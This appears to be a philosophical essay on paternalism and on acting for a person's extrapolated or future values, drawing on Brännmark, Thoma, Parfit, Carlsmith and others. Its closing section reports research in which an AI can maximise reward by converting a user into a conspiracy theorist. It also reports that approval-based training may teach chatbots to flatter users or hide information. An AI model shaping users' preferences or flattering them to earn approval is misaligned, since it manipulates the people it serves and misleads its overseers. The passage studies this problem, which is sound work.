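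Suppose Agnes's brother defines a person's own ends as the ones she would have after ideal reflection. By that definition he has only corrected her means, so his act gets the milder label of means paternalism. But the church still hasn't received its money, and he hasn't treated Agnes any better.

Part of this objection is hard to answer. If paternalism is wrong because it substitutes someone else's judgment for a person's own, as Cholbi thinks, then redefining her ends doesn't remove the wrong. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that internal paternalism still replaces the judgments a person makes now with those she would make under suitable conditions. In practice, the paternalist also has to estimate what those judgments would be, and Ben-Moshe warns that the paternalist may just be projecting his own values onto her.

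Under the new label, means paternalism also loses much of what made it seem mild. Fred can open box B and see that he has what he wanted, but when Agnes looks at her savings account, she sees that her brother has disobeyed her. He claims to have succeeded by a standard she doesn't hold yet, so she can't use it to judge the result.

A better reply for a defender of extrapolation is that people *already* want their ends to survive correction. Few people would be happy to learn that they had devoted their lives to a mistake. Grill thinks that striving to be informed and coherent is part of being a somewhat rational agent. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that we may not want an AI to do things in our name that our future selves will predictably regret. He would also have the extrapolation take into account whether Fred wants a particular desire to be part of his volition. If Fred already wants his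 ends to survive correction, a helper who follows his corrected ends is serving an end he has now.

This is a real argument, because it depends on what people want and could be false of some of them. It works well for many ordinary ends. Asked whether she would still want to give the money if there were no God, Agnes might say she would rather leave it to her children. Her end would then depend on a condition of her own, that God exists.

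But the wish to be corrected is one end among others, and people give it different weights. Agnes may think that faith should hold firm against doubt, so that a version of herself who lost her faith through reading would have failed a test. Yudkowsky assures believers that if some scripture is the source of all goodness, an extrapolation would discover this. That should satisfy a believer who is sure her faith would survive any amount of learning, but not one who thinks her faith shouldn't depend on what an extrapolation would find.

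Wanting to be corrected is also different from wanting other people to act on the correction before it happens. A scientist who hopes someone will refute her theory if it is false wants to see the evidence; she doesn't want a colleague to withdraw her papers because he predicts she will change her mind. Agnes may likewise want to know the truth about God without wanting her brother to spend her money as though she had already learned it.

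The reply therefore supports extrapolation only as far as the person now wants to be corrected. If Agnes now wants her giving to depend on what she would believe after years of study, and wants her brother to act on his forecast of that, then he is serving her current ends and Scoccia could agree. If she doesn't, he is replacing her ends, even if he says he is serving her ideal self. He could ask her what she wants, but she could then tell him to pay the church.

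## Whether there is a fact about what a person would want

In the example of Agnes, it was a given that several years of study would end her faith, so her brother had something to predict. For real people, the effect of study may be less definite. Agnes might lose her faith if she read the historians first and keep it if she read the theologians first, with nothing about her making either order the right one. There would then be facts about what she would want after studying in a particular order, but no fact about what she would want after studying.

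If there is no fact about what a person would want, a helper who acts for her has to make the choice himself. Suppose nothing about Nora settles how she would weigh her father against her wages after a month of thinking. If her friend puts her on the bus and says he is following her considered wishes, he has chosen the weight himself. The designers of an AI that extrapolated her wishes would also be choosing it for her.

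### Brännmark's argument

The philosopher Johan Brännmark thinks such gaps are common. He is writing about means paternalists such as Sunstein and Thaler, who once described well-being in terms of what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. Brännmark calls this kind of idealised self a RICO, short for a rational, informed and in-control version of ourselves.

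He sees why means paternalists want such a figure. Without it, they have trouble showing that people who depart from economists' models are making mistakes rather than just thinking differently. They also need a way to choose between what people do and what they say. A man who eats tasty food every day may say in a calm moment that he prefers healthy food, but he may only be saying what he thinks others expect. Officials could also defend one rule for everybody more easily if people would want much the same things once they stopped making errors.

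Nobody knows exactly what Nora's idealised self would want. There may be an answer that we don't know, or there may be no answer, as with the ending of a novel whose author died halfway through. Philosophers call the first problem epistemic and the second ontic. Sunstein treats the problem as epistemic. He regards the judgments of informed choosers as the standard to aim at, even without reliable evidence of what they would do. Brännmark thinks the problem is often ontic. He calls it a "myth of the hidden" to assume that everyone has a determinate set of true preferences that could be uncovered.

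Brännmark sees problems with both the ideal self and the actual self from which it is extrapolated. It is unclear what complete information or unlimited self-control would be. He takes this seriously, but he puts more weight on the problem with the actual self. An extrapolation needs a set of preferences to start from, and Nora may not have one. She may lean towards the shift when a bill has just arrived and towards the visit when her father has just phoned. Before anyone can improve her preferences, they have to decide which of these leanings to count. The leanings also depend partly on the biases that the extrapolation is meant to remove, so she would already have to be something like a RICO to supply unbiased preferences. The extrapolation could proceed in many ways from this unclear starting point, and Brännmark sees no reason in principle to expect them all to give the same result.

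One could reply that Nora's brain is in a definite state, so any exact procedure applied to it would give a definite result. Brännmark grants that she is a determinate physical being with determinate dispositions. But different procedures might give different results, and someone has to choose the procedure. A computer that simulated Nora's month of thinking would output an answer whether or not she had one, so the output alone is no evidence that she did.

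### Conly's reply

Conly, who would ban cigarettes, responds to this sort of worry by suggesting that much of the indeterminacy concerns means. On her view, people know what they want to achieve but are unsure how best to achieve it, so irrelevant influences can sway them. If she is right, the unsettled preferences are the ones that a means paternalist proposes to correct anyway.

Brännmark answers that a person can value freedom, health, pleasure and companionship without having a clear preference between them. There may be no fact, for instance, about whether she would rather have a somewhat longer healthy life or a somewhat shorter one full of tasty food. People hardly ever face that choice, since they usually choose between things like this apple and that deep-fried Mars bar, and chance strongly affects the balance they end up with. The values are also vague. Someone may say that she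 prefers freedom to companionship without being able to say what counts as either. Brännmark doubts that we would think a person wise if she had settled all this in advance, since it makes sense to let experience shape what we care about.

If ends include weights, Brännmark has the stronger argument in this exchange. Ruth and Tom, the two smokers, gave the harm of a serious illness exact weights of 50 and 20. A real smoker might have only a rough range, say from 25 to 40. At the true risk of 30%, the expected harm would then lie anywhere between 7.5 and 12, while her benefit from smoking is 10. There would be no fact about whether she would stop if she knew the risk, and so no fact about whether hiding the cigarettes served her ends.

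But Conly is right about other cases. Brännmark discusses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants gin and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. However vague his other preferences are, he has made a mistake about means. Brännmark accepts this but says we don't need an ideal self to explain it. The example still shows that some questions about what a person would want can have answers even if some of her ends are indeterminate.

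### The inner rational agent

Economists who try to work out what people would choose without errors of reasoning call this *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Behavioural economists study the shell in detail, but they assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences without explaining its psychology.

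One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given the mug and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so it seems irrational for the wording to make such a difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

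Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would settle such questions by imagining a man called Joe in a cafeteria, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the published information in the world. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was displayed.

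SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to compare the two, and there may be no correct formula for that. If he concludes that neither is more valuable, he will feel the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front of him, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following it. Even if a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner could make one up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had secretly held it all along.

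Defenders of purification don't have to believe in an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that they can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. On this kind of view, her purified preferences are the ones she *ought* to have, given her other attitudes.

That removes the implausible psychology, but it doesn't fill the gap. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have precise and consistent preferences, and argues that there may still be several equally good ways for them to get there. Her example is someone choosing between flats:

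| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat C** | Small | Medium | Close |
| **Flat D** | Medium | Short | Far away |
| **Flat E** | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose this person prefers whichever flat is better on more of the three features. She prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and closeness to nature, and C to E for its commute and closeness to nature. Her preferences form a cycle, so an estate agent who charged a fee for every swap could keep taking her money. She has good reason to settle on a ranking, but perhaps nothing in her attitudes determines which flat should come first.

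According to Thoma, the fallacy is to infer that because she ought to settle on a precise ranking, there already is one by which to measure her welfare. Until she settles on one, nobody has a basis for ascribing one to her. An official might instead call her vague desires irrational and give her more precise ones, but Thoma points out that this would no longer be merely means paternalism. If he puts flat D first on her behalf, he has supplied an end that she didn't have.

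### Rosati and Sobel on full information

In 1994 David Sobel raised a related difficulty for theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want with full information. He argued that an idealised self would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that one person may be unable to know them all. Part of what Agnes's religious life is like, for example, may be that she has never seriously considered living in any other way. If her idealised self has already lived as an atheist, she can't experience that kind of faith, only the faith of someone who has come back to it.

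She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But she would then remember judging the same things quite differently in different lives, and would have to compare the lives from some point of view. Sobel doubted that her final point of view would deserve special authority just because it came last.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A restless person may be unable to see what is good about a quiet life however much she learns about it. To appreciate every life fully, she would need traits she lacks, some of which may be incompatible with each other. The resulting person might also be so alien to her that she had no reason to care what that person wanted. Railton's ideal adviser avoids some problems by advising the actual person, but he still has to be fully informed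 first.

These objections are most damaging to theories that require *complete* knowledge. Fred can learn which box holds the diamond without having lived every possible life. The objections also matter less when an extrapolation goes only a short distance, as when Nora learns that her father is lonely. But they are unavoidable when we ask how Agnes would rank a life of faith against a life without it, because there may be no neutral standpoint from which she could compare the two.

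### What behaviour can reveal

Even if a person does have definite ends, an observer may be unable to work them out from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about this for AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by two things that nobody can see directly. Her *reward function*, R, says how good each action is for her in each situation. Her *planner*, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Her behaviour, π, is the result of applying one to the other:

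p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, so he can predict everything she will ever do. He still can't recover her reward function R, because *any* reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For example, a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is will fit them all.

Joe shows how bad this can be. All the observer knows is that Joe always takes whichever food is in front.

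| What Joe wants | How he chooses | Effect of putting the fruit in front |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Takes whatever is in front | Corrects his means |
| Cake | Takes whatever is in front | Works against his ends |
| Whatever is in front | Perfectly | None, since he succeeds either way |
| Whatever is at the back | As badly as possible | None, since he fails either way |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | None, since he has no ends to serve |

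Every row predicts the same behaviour, so watching Joe for longer won't help. Most people would rule out the last three rows at once because they seem absurd. A scientist might try to justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Joe has to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a plain description of that behaviour. But one can build each of the absurd explanations from that plain description with a few extra lines of code:

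complexity of any explanation ≥ complexity of the behaviour − a small amount

complexity of an absurd explanation ≤ complexity of the behaviour + a small amount

The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a human being is usually more complex, because it also has to say which parts of her behaviour are errors. For any sensible account there is also a mirror image, about equally simple, in which she wants exactly the opposite and plans exactly the wrong way round. (What counts as short depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages.)

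The theorem shows that an observer can't infer whether Joe prefers cake or fruit without an assumption that goes beyond his behaviour. It doesn't show that Joe has no preference, and he may know that he wants the fruit. Asking him helps only if the observer assumes that he is sincere and knows his own mind, because his answer is also behaviour. A complete readout of his brain, such as Yudkowsky imagines, would contain more than behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which of the processes in it were wants and which were errors.

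Researchers usually get round the problem by adding such assumptions. Some treat people as rational apart from random slips, while others build in a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an attempt to learn the planner, which relied either on the person being nearly rational or on training examples. These methods don't refute the theorem, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the position is hopeless. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share many of the assumptions a machine would need.

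This agreement is enough to settle the cases of Fred's box and the glass of petrol, but not the cases where paternalism is most contentious. For example, Nora's friend thinks she takes Saturday shifts out of habit, which he regards as an error. She might say she likes being someone her colleagues can rely on. Both explanations fit everything she has done so far.

### Confronting people with their inconsistencies

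People can sometimes say for themselves whether a choice was a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in 1954, after the economist Maurice Allais gave him two hypothetical choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage, like many others, chose the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2.5 million in the second.

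These two choices violate expected utility theory, which Savage himself defended. If winning nothing has a value of 0, $500,000 a value of 1 and $2.5 million a value of *x*, the first choice requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1*x*, so *x* must be less than 1.1. The second requires 0.1*x* > 0.11, so *x* must be more than 1.1. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that only eleven made any difference. He then decided that he preferred the safer option in both cases, and said he had corrected an error.

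But Savage could also have become consistent by taking the risk both times. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how he made up his mind, but they see no reason to think his particular reflections led to the only correct answer. If he had thought about the gambles in a different order, he might have ended up with a value of *x* above 1.1 and been just as satisfied.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) tested whether ordinary people react as Savage did. The experimenters first explained six principles of consistent choice to 110 laboratory subjects. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Subjects could let a principle determine a relevant choice or make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. The subjects then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the principles. Finally, the experimenters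 showed them where they had broken a principle they had adopted, and let them change the lottery choice, drop the principle, do some of both or leave things as they were.

Subjects adopted the principles about 85% of the time, and Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of subjects adopted all six. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the experimenters also offered reversed versions, such as choosing C over A in the example above. Subjects adopted those only about 10% of the time. But endorsing a principle did not make them better at following it. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a principle they had adopted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases and dropped the principle in 13%. In just over a third of cases they left the inconsistency alone, while still saying they wanted to follow the principle.

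In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method with nearly 600 Cornell students, who chose between hypothetical retirement investments. On average, the students' reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the principles.

The pattern may not hold for every principle. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one principle at a time. People were more likely to revise choices that broke a genuine principle than choices that broke a reversed one, but only for two of the six principles: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for that rule, with smaller effects. For the other four, including the independence principle that Savage had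 broken, the researchers found no evidence that people regarded violations as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated principles even when someone points them out.

These experiments give extrapolation some support. People have standards for their own choices and often welcome a chance to meet them. But the choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory were between lotteries with prizes of at most $30, which are very different from choices about faith or family. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, adds that experiments of this sort all involve some "education" or "preaching", so the teaching may produce part of the change. Most importantly, a revised choice shows only where one course of reflection led a person. To find out whether she had a single considered preference, an experimenter would have to take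 her through several courses of reflection, each without memory of the others, and see whether she always reached the same preference.

### Acting only where extrapolations agree

A cautious helper could imagine carrying out that test and act only when every reasonable extrapolation gives the same answer. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed something similar for actual choices. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a planner would first set aside choices that a person made when she couldn't pay attention or process the information properly. He would then follow her preference between two things only if it stayed the same however the options were presented. Where her choices still varied, he would have to accept the ambiguity. Thoma says that such approaches avoid the precision fallacy because they don't require a complete ranking.

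Suppose a Saturday shift is worth 10 to Nora, and a visit to her father is worth 10 multiplied by a weight that reflection could leave anywhere between 0.8 and 1.3. The visit is then worth between 8 and 13, which could be less or more than the shift, so her friend should leave the decision to her. If her father has just gone into hospital and this doubles the value of a visit, it is worth between 16 and 26. On every extrapolation, she would now prefer to go, even though the weight is as unsettled as before.

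The rule works well in such cases, but the friend still has to decide which extrapolations are reasonable. He can get agreement even on an ordinary visit if he excludes weights below 1.1, while admitting weights as low as 0.4 loses him agreement even when her father is in hospital. So he can still bring in his own ends through the range he allows. He can reduce this risk by including extrapolations he dislikes and by letting Nora say which kinds of reflection she would trust.

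Agreement about what Agnes would want after years of study also wouldn't make it what she wants now. And some people have to act even when the extrapolations disagree. The manager of Joe's cafeteria, for example, has to put either the cake or the fruit in front, and she can't wait for Joe to develop a stable preference.

### Providing goods that suit almost any end

Brännmark's own solution, which he calls *generic* means paternalism, would give the manager a reason to choose the fruit. He abandons the idealised self and relies on what John Rawls called *primary goods*, such as health, wealth, income, liberty and autonomy. People can generally be expected to want more of these because they are useful for many different plans. A government can know that health is useful to most people without knowing how Joe would rank fruit and cake after ideal reflection. It can also judge risks to health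 much better for a whole population than for one man.

He argues that welfare states already work this way. They offer everyone services such as health care and education, and don't let people trade one for more of another. He also thinks that single choices are a poor guide to what people want when harm builds up slowly. One bowl of salty snacks makes almost no difference to anyone's risk of a heart attack, so a person never chooses between snacks and a healthy heart. But many bowls together may lead to a result that is clearly bad by her own desires. On this approach, banning trans fats could be fairly easy to justify, since it would protect health and take away few options people care about.

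The proposal is most convincing when a government gives people goods and lets them decide how to use them. If Nora had an extra free Saturday each month, she could spend it with her father, earn more money or stay in bed, and nobody would need to know which her idealised self preferred.

Making people pursue a primary good is different because, as Dworkin saw, such goods compete with others. Brännmark acknowledges that the usual lists of primary goods leave out pleasure, so on his approach officials weigh better health mainly against lost liberty and autonomy, not against the pleasure of eating or smoking. Tom would go on smoking for pleasure even if he knew the risks. His main reason for smoking would hardly count on this approach, so a tax that made him stop for the sake of his health would still be ends paternalism in his case.

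## When reflection changes values

Suppose there is a definite answer about Nora, and after a month of thinking she would give her father more weight against her wages. Whether her friend serves her ends by getting her onto the bus still depends on how that change would come about. She might notice that she has been breaking her own rule about family, slowly learn to enjoy visits that bore her at first, or change only because somebody had talked her into going every week. The new weight could be the same in each case, but her friend has a much better claim to be acting on *her* values if she would be following her own rule than if he had persuaded her.

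### Four ways values change

Nora has always thought badly of people who neglect their parents for money. If she looked through her diary and saw that she had visited her father twice in a year, she would decide that she was one of those people and change how she spent her weekends. This is *correction by a standard the person already holds*. Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred of Steve would lead to a similar change. How far a friend can act on such a correction in advance depends on how strong the standard already is. If Nora already cares more about her standard than about her wages and just hasn't noticed that she is breaking it, she is mistaken about a fact, and her friend is correcting her means. If she would have to come to care more about the standard before it outranked her wages, he is acting on a priority she doesn't have yet, though he can at least point to something she believes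 now.

People also set out to acquire values. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to love it. She doesn't love it yet, so that love can't be her reason for going. But she isn't really there for the grade either, since she would be disappointed if she got a good one and still didn't enjoy the music. Callard calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that it rests on a value she only partly grasps and expects to understand better. Until then, she may need help from cruder motives, such as promising herself a treat for sitting through a symphony.

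A friend who buys the student a concert ticket is serving an end she has now, which is to *come to* love the music. He would be wrong to treat her as though she already loved it, for example by replacing all her pop records with string quartets. Nobody can learn to love the music on her behalf, and she might find that she doesn't care for it. Similarly, if Nora aspires to be closer to her father, her friend can offer to go with her, but he can't assume that she already has the closeness she is working towards.

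Some changes in values are harder to predict. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes the philosopher L. A. Paul's definitions of two kinds of *transformative experience*. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. It is *personally* transformative if it changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which can be both.

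Paul's most famous example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it's wonderful but that you can't understand it until you try. The weighted sum that describes Nora's choice between the subway and the bus doesn't work here, because you can't put a value on being a vampire before you know what it is like. Your friends' reports don't help much either, since they are judging by the tastes of vampires. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. In a passage from her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she says there is something to learn even if the choice makes life harder.

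If a vampire bites you in your sleep because he knows you will be glad of it, he isn't serving any end you already have. If you had told him you wanted to find out what being a vampire is like, he would be serving that end, but wanting to find out doesn't commit you in advance to a vampire's tastes. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) extends the problem to people who try to plan their lives by evidence and reason, because such choices change what they care about in ways they can't fully anticipate.

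Finally, the *intervention itself* can cause the change. Suppose Nora's friend talks her into visiting her father every Saturday for six months. By then she has lost touch with her colleagues, the visits have become the best part of her week, and she thanks him. Her new preference is *endogenous*, meaning that the intervention being assessed produced it. The friend may have predicted her thanks correctly, but he also caused them, and she might have been just as content if he had left her at work. This gives him the weakest claim of all to have served the ends she had at the start.

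Real changes in values often mix these kinds. Becoming a parent is one of Paul's main examples of a transformative experience, but Callard objects to treating it as a single leap, since many people spend years growing into the role. A music teacher also helps cause her student's love of music, but the student asked for that influence, while Nora didn't ask for her friend's.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

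Thaler and Sunstein promise that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves," which leaves open when people do the judging. In a 2018 comment, Sunstein divides the cases into three groups.

Some people have clear preferences beforehand, and a nudge helps them act on those preferences. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. A second group has self-control problems. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and gives up when the government puts graphic pictures on the packets. The third group consists of people who would be content with either of two outcomes, or whose later preferences depend on the nudge. Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor emphasizes what he could lose by refusing, but not if the doctor emphasizes the risks. Sunstein accepts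 that the standard doesn't single out one answer for people like Thomas.

Sunstein was responding to the economist Robert Sugden, who had asked in 2017 whether people really want others to nudge them towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden argued that defenders of nudges are too quick to put people in Ted's group, and he repeated this objection in a reply to Sunstein. A woman who breaks a New Year's resolution to eat less may think that she has failed, but she may also have changed her mind, or never have taken the resolution very seriously. Sugden would prefer economists to protect people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. He thinks someone who wants different things at different times can regard all her choices as her own, without having to think of some as errors.

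Sugden is right that a broken resolution is poor evidence of a wish for help. His objection is weaker in Ted's case, because Ted already wished he could stop smoking before anyone put pictures on his cigarettes. But even if the two of them agreed about everyone in Ted's group, Thomas's doctor would not know what to say.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) have since discussed cases like Thomas's together in *As Judged by Themselves*. The standard appeals to liberals because it gives people's own judgments the final authority, but Paul and Sunstein argue that it is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy with their choices either way. Suppose a government runs a campaign to persuade undecided couples to have children. The couples it persuades may well be glad to be parents, but they might also have been glad not to be parents if there had been no campaign. The government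 could then truthfully report that people approve of its policy whether or not it ran the campaign.

Paul and Sunstein think the government may be able to settle such cases by asking which choice gives people more welfare, although they acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. But if the couples' own judgments support both lives equally, the government has to get its measure of welfare from somewhere else, and it then comes closer to choosing the couples' ends for them.

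### Consent that comes afterwards

The same difficulty affects an older defence of paternalism. In his 1971 essay, Dworkin wrote that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction. He called this *future-oriented consent*, because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, not what he welcomes now. Nora's friend could make the same wager. But if later consent were enough, brainwashing would be justified whenever it made the person approve of having been brainwashed.

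One way to test later consent is to ask what the person would have thought if nobody had intervened.

| | With the intervention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Text messages for Luke** | Glad to get them | Sorry that he missed his medicine |
| **A campaign for parenthood** | Glad to have children | Glad not to have children |
| **Brainwashing by a sect** | Glad to have joined | Glad to have stayed out |
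| **School for a reluctant child** | Glad to have gone | Perhaps content, without knowing what he missed |

Luke's approval is good evidence, because he would have wanted the messages in either case. The sect member's approval is worthless as a defence of the sect, because it depends entirely on what the sect did to him. The campaign is much more respectable than the brainwashing, but the parents' gratitude doesn't justify it any better, because they would have approved of whichever outcome occurred.

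The schoolchild is a hard case for this test, because most people think parents are right to send him to school even if he would have been happy without it. They could say that his unschooled contentment counts for less because it rests on ignorance, or that school leaves him more able to decide for himself how to live. Those are good reasons to educate him, but they don't depend on whether he is later grateful. A young child also has few settled ends to override. Nora is an adult with a job and her own views about her weekends, so her friend can't use the parents' argument. Her later thanks don't support his case either if she would have been equally content with her shifts.

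### Parfit's young Russian

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case that raises doubts about whether later values deserve priority because people tend to grow wiser. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that a husband who has lost them would be only his corrupted later self. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for her consent, and in middle age he does ask.

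If later values always had priority, his wife should agree. But many readers feel that she would betray the young man by agreeing. Parfit suggests that she may think only the young man could release her from her promise, and that it may seem to her that he no longer exists.

However, readers' sympathies may depend more on what happens to the land than on the order of events. Suppose instead that the young man was a harsh landowner who made his wife promise never to let him lower the rents, and that he became kinder with age. Far fewer people would want her to keep that promise. To test whether time matters, we have to keep the values the same and change how he acquired them.

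Suppose the Russian has learned from other estates that peasants who received land this way lost it to moneylenders within a year. He cares about the peasants as much as ever, and now wants to keep the land in trust for them. His wife could revoke the document for the *young* man's sake, because he wanted to help the peasants and was wrong about how. Suppose instead that the Russian has spent twenty years dining with other landowners and has got used to comfort. He is equally sincere, but the young man would see no good reason in those dinners to change his mind, and had predicted that something like this would happen.

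In both versions the change comes later, so lateness can't be what gives the middle-aged man his authority in the first. Nora's friend therefore has to show that her devotion to her father would come about in a way she has reason to trust from her point of view this morning, not just that it would come after her devotion to her wages.

### Values reached and values predicted

Suppose he can show that Nora would change her mind through careful thought, without pressure from anyone, and in a way she would respect. This morning, she still hasn't done any of that thinking.

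If Nora spent the month reflecting, she would decide which friends to listen to, notice when an argument was swaying her through guilt, and eventually make up her mind that her father mattered more than the money. This new priority would be hers partly because she had chosen it rather than just discovered it. Even a prediction that matched her decision in every detail would not be a decision. If a friend correctly foresees in May that Nora will agree to marry someone in June, she is not yet engaged, and he should not send out the invitations. Likewise, a value that someone predicts Nora will reach is not yet one she has made her own.

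This argument applies even if the friend is reliable and Nora would reason badly. Someone who makes a poor decision can take responsibility for it and revise it, but if Nora wakes up in a life arranged around a decision she never made, she can only accept or reject it.

The best reply is that someone in Agnes's position may *want* her future insight used now. If her father has a week to live and she needs a month of thinking to reach the right conclusion, she will reach it after he has died. She might well say to her friend, "If you can see that I'm going to regret this, don't let me do it." The reply is also strong when a choice is irreversible or when the person will never be able to do the thinking herself. But wanting to avoid regret over a dying parent is different from wanting somebody to manage her ordinary Saturdays according to values she doesn't yet hold.

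### The regress

A person who wants to follow her wiser self needs some idea of what would make that self wiser, and reflection can change this idea too. Nora may now think that good reflection means talking things over with people who love her. After a month of this, she may decide that those people were the problem and that she should have thought alone. A month alone might then lead her to a third view of how to think. If her friend has to follow the standards she would have after reflection, he needs to know which kind of reflection to use, and she would have to reflect on that as well.

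Carlsmith (2021) discusses this regress at length in *On the limits of idealized values*. He considers the view that something is valuable for a person if and because an idealised version of that person would value it. To show how hard it is to choose the right version, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealised self has read everything, that self has read the novel and will regard egoism as a discovery. The altruist, who hasn't read it, may regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing, and knowing in advance how he would feel after reading it doesn't tell him which view is right.

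Carlsmith points out two problems with letting a person's present attitudes decide which kind of idealisation counts. Those attitudes may conflict, and people can be wrong about how to reflect, just as they can be wrong about anything else. The alternative, using the kind of idealisation she would choose if already idealised, is circular. Requiring her idealised self to approve of the process that created it doesn't help much, because someone who brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips could easily make him describe the experience as seeing the light. Checking each step with more reflection leads to a regress. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years could make a mistake, one could always ask for a hundred copies and a longer time.

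Carlsmith allows that different ways of reflecting might converge on much the same values, which would make the choice between them less important. But they may not converge, for the reasons Brännmark gives for thinking that people often have no determinate preferences to extrapolate. Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions, and has to create herself actively, often here and now. She can still treat an imagined wiser self as an adviser and decide how much authority to give it. Like Brännmark, he thinks plain mistakes about means pose a much smaller problem.

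His argument limits the reply about future insight but doesn't refute it. Nora can stop the regress at any point by telling her friend which kind of reflection she trusts, and he can then act on that as one of her present ends. But he can't keep replacing her instruction with the one she would give after more thought, and then the one after that, and still claim that she is in charge.

### Bob, Diana and eight notions of alignment

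Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, face the same problem in mathematical form. Most of their methods represent what a person wants with a single, fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the AI acts in a series of steps, and each action can change the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function. A person in one state can also have views about what the AI should do when she is in another.

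Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates each step without conspiracies at 10 and each step with them at −100. Showing him conspiracies turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at 100 and not being shown them at −100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. What the AI should do over three steps depends on whose ratings count:

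| Whose ratings count | Do nothing | Show conspiracies | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he is at each step** | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| **Bob as he is at the end** | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Shows them |
| **Bob as he is at the start** | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Nothing |

With only two steps, the AI in the top row would leave Bob alone, because one good step only cancels the bad one. With three, the good steps outweigh the bad one, so it would convert him. The middle row expresses later consent mathematically, and there a single step is enough for the AI to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the middle row, since people rate an answer after reading it. An AI trained this way may learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information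 from them.

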